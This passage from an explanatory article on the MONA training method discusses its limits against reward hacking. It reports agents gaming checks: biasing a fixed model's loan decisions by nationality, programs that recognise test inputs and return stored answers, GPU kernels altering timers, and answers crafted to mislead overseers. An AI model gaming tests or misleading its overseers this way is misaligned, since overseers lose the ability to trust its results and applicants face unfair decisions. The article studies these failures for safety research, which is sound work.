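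In an intermediate version of MONA tested on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that led the fixed model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Training was still short-sighted, but the approval depended on the outcome.

A prediction market, in which traders bet on the result, could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score. An overseer who relied on the market price would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to score well.

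Filan raised a related objection, which he credits to a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an overseer reads the opening paragraph and predicts a bestseller. If the book would sell well because it is effective propaganda, and the overseer does not realise this, the approval rewards the first step towards writing propaganda. The danger comes from overseers who can predict a good result but not the harmful way the system would achieve it. An overseer who could not predict the sales would have no reason to favour that opening, and one who also foresaw the propaganda would reject it.

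Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought such overseers would be rare. They may be more common when an agent delegates work. A manager may correctly expect a contractor to meet a sales target without knowing how the contractor will do it. The grid experiments do not settle the matter, because their approval errors were random, whereas people who misunderstand a plan tend to repeat the same mistake.

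*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later preprint, reports that the published code for the grid task again produced an ordinary agent that learned the exploit and a MONA agent that did not. It also tests approval learned by a model in place of ideal approval, which is calculated from an agent that already did the task correctly. Agents trained with learned approval did not perform as well as those trained with ideal approval. The result with learned approval is closer to what developers would face, because a real overseer would not have such an agent to calculate from. But it comes from the same small grid and does not show how language models would behave.

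### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This can work even if the tests are varied, and it happens entirely in the second step. A penalty of 0.002 per character, separate from MONA, removed the reward advantage of these long programs. Many of the GPU exploits also took only one step, since a single submitted kernel could alter the timer or return a stored answer.

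The agent also has an incentive to make each step look as good as possible to the overseer. Lindner told Filan that RLHF is in a sense already a form of MONA, because it usually trains a chatbot on one response at a time. The misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore show a problem that MONA does not solve.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that exploits within one step are easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation or reach a situation that nobody understands. How much easier depends on how much the agent can do in a step. A reviewer can closely examine a step of one line of code, but may not be able to tell what the finished program will do. With steps that each contain a week's work, the reviewer faces much the same problem as before. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system could not cause catastrophic harm or set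 up a plan that people could not reverse. Developers would have to estimate that length before they knew everything the system could do.
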